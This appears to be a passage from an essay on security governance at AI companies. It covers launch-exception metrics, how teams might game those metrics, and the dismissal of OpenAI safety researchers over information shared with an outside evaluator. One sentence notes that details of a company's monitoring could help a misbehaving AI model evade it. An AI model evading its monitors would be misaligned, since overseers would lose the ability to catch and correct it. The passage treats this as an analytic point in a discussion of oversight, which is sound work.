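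| Product | Days from first contact to launch | Exception filed | At the end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar assistant | 45 | 20 days before launch | Closed |
| Meeting notes | 30 | 9 days before | Renewed |
| Translation | 21 | 5 days before | Closed |
| Browser add-on | 12 | 2 days before | Renewed |
| Voice mode | 6 | 1 day after | Renewed |
| Shared-file search | 3 | 4 days after | No end date |
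| Coding agent, test version | −2 | 10 days after | No end date |
| Image tool | −9 | 15 days after | Renewed |

The median lead time is 9 days, halfway between the two middle values of 12 and 6. Teams filed four of the eight exceptions (50%) after launch. Managers renewed four of the six exceptions that reached an end date (67%).

The email company's confirmation screen took three weeks to build, so nine days would not have been enough. By the time security hears about a typical product at this rival, the company can only delay the launch or grant an exception. Based on the other two figures, managers seem to usually choose the exception, often after launch, and then extend it.

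Each measure can mislead. The median lead time doesn't show that two products launched before anyone told security, so the company should report those separately. It should also take its list of launches from the release log, because its register omits launches that never reached security. If the log contained four such launches, they would rank below every other launch, and the median for all 12 would fall from 9 days to half a day.

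Missing end dates can make the renewal rate look better than it is. If a manager divides the four renewals by all eight exceptions, the rate drops to 50%, because the two exceptions that never expire are counted as if they had closed. Late filings from genuine emergencies belong in a separate count.

Teams will also learn to game the figures, most easily by inviting a security engineer to an early meeting without showing them anything. The date of first contact should therefore be the day security received a design detailed enough to test.

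No accepted standard exists for these numbers, and eight exceptions are too few to tell a trend from chance. The measures are more useful for comparing product lines, or this year with last year, than for ranking companies.

### What happens to people who object

None of these records will be complete if people think they could be fired for objecting. A security manager at Twitter received a screenshot of a text message in which Musk told staff to give an executive assistant immediate access to certain systems and said anyone standing in the way would be fired. The manager thought the access didn't match the assistant's job. Harris reported no threats at Microsoft, but he said someone who saw a serious problem there had "no place to go" outside the chain of managers who had already refused.

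OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in the autumn of 2026. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), the company suspected them of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation.

On 9 October, after the three researchers had published a letter to its safety oversight groups, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not specify the information or the policies, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

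The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored. According to the letter, he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI fired all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". The three also fear that the way OpenAI has talked about the dismissals has discouraged staff from disagreeing openly.

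Outsiders can't yet tell which account is closer to the truth, and both could be partly right. An AI company has good reasons for confidentiality, since details of its monitoring could help an attacker or a misbehaving model evade it. Someone who raises safety concerns can also break a legitimate rule. But a company can choose to enforce a rule it usually ignores against an employee it finds inconvenient.

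OpenAI's case would be strong if it had told Korbak in writing what he could share with METR and he shared more than that. It would be weaker if the limits were vague or if colleagues had shared similar material without losing their jobs. It would also matter whether the researchers had criticised the work of the people who decided to dismiss them.

California's whistleblower rules cover reports to managers with the authority to act and to certain public authorities, so they would probably not protect an employee who made the same report to a private evaluator.

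A company can reduce the suspicion by having someone outside the employee's management chain review the dismissal of anyone who recently filed a security objection. The reviewer, who would preferably answer to the board, would check that the company had enforced its rule the same way for others. An objection shouldn't protect anyone who has leaked secrets, but the review would give colleagues some reason to believe that the objection wasn't the real cause of the dismissal.

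The company can also track what happens to objectors as a group. Suppose ten people filed objections last year and three of them have since left, while 10% of employees usually leave each year. If objecting had no effect on whether people left, there would still be about a 7% chance of losing three or more of the ten. The company would have reason to read their exit interviews, but not enough evidence to accuse anyone. If fewer people object the following year, the company should be as cautious about welcoming the drop as it would be about a fall in exceptions.
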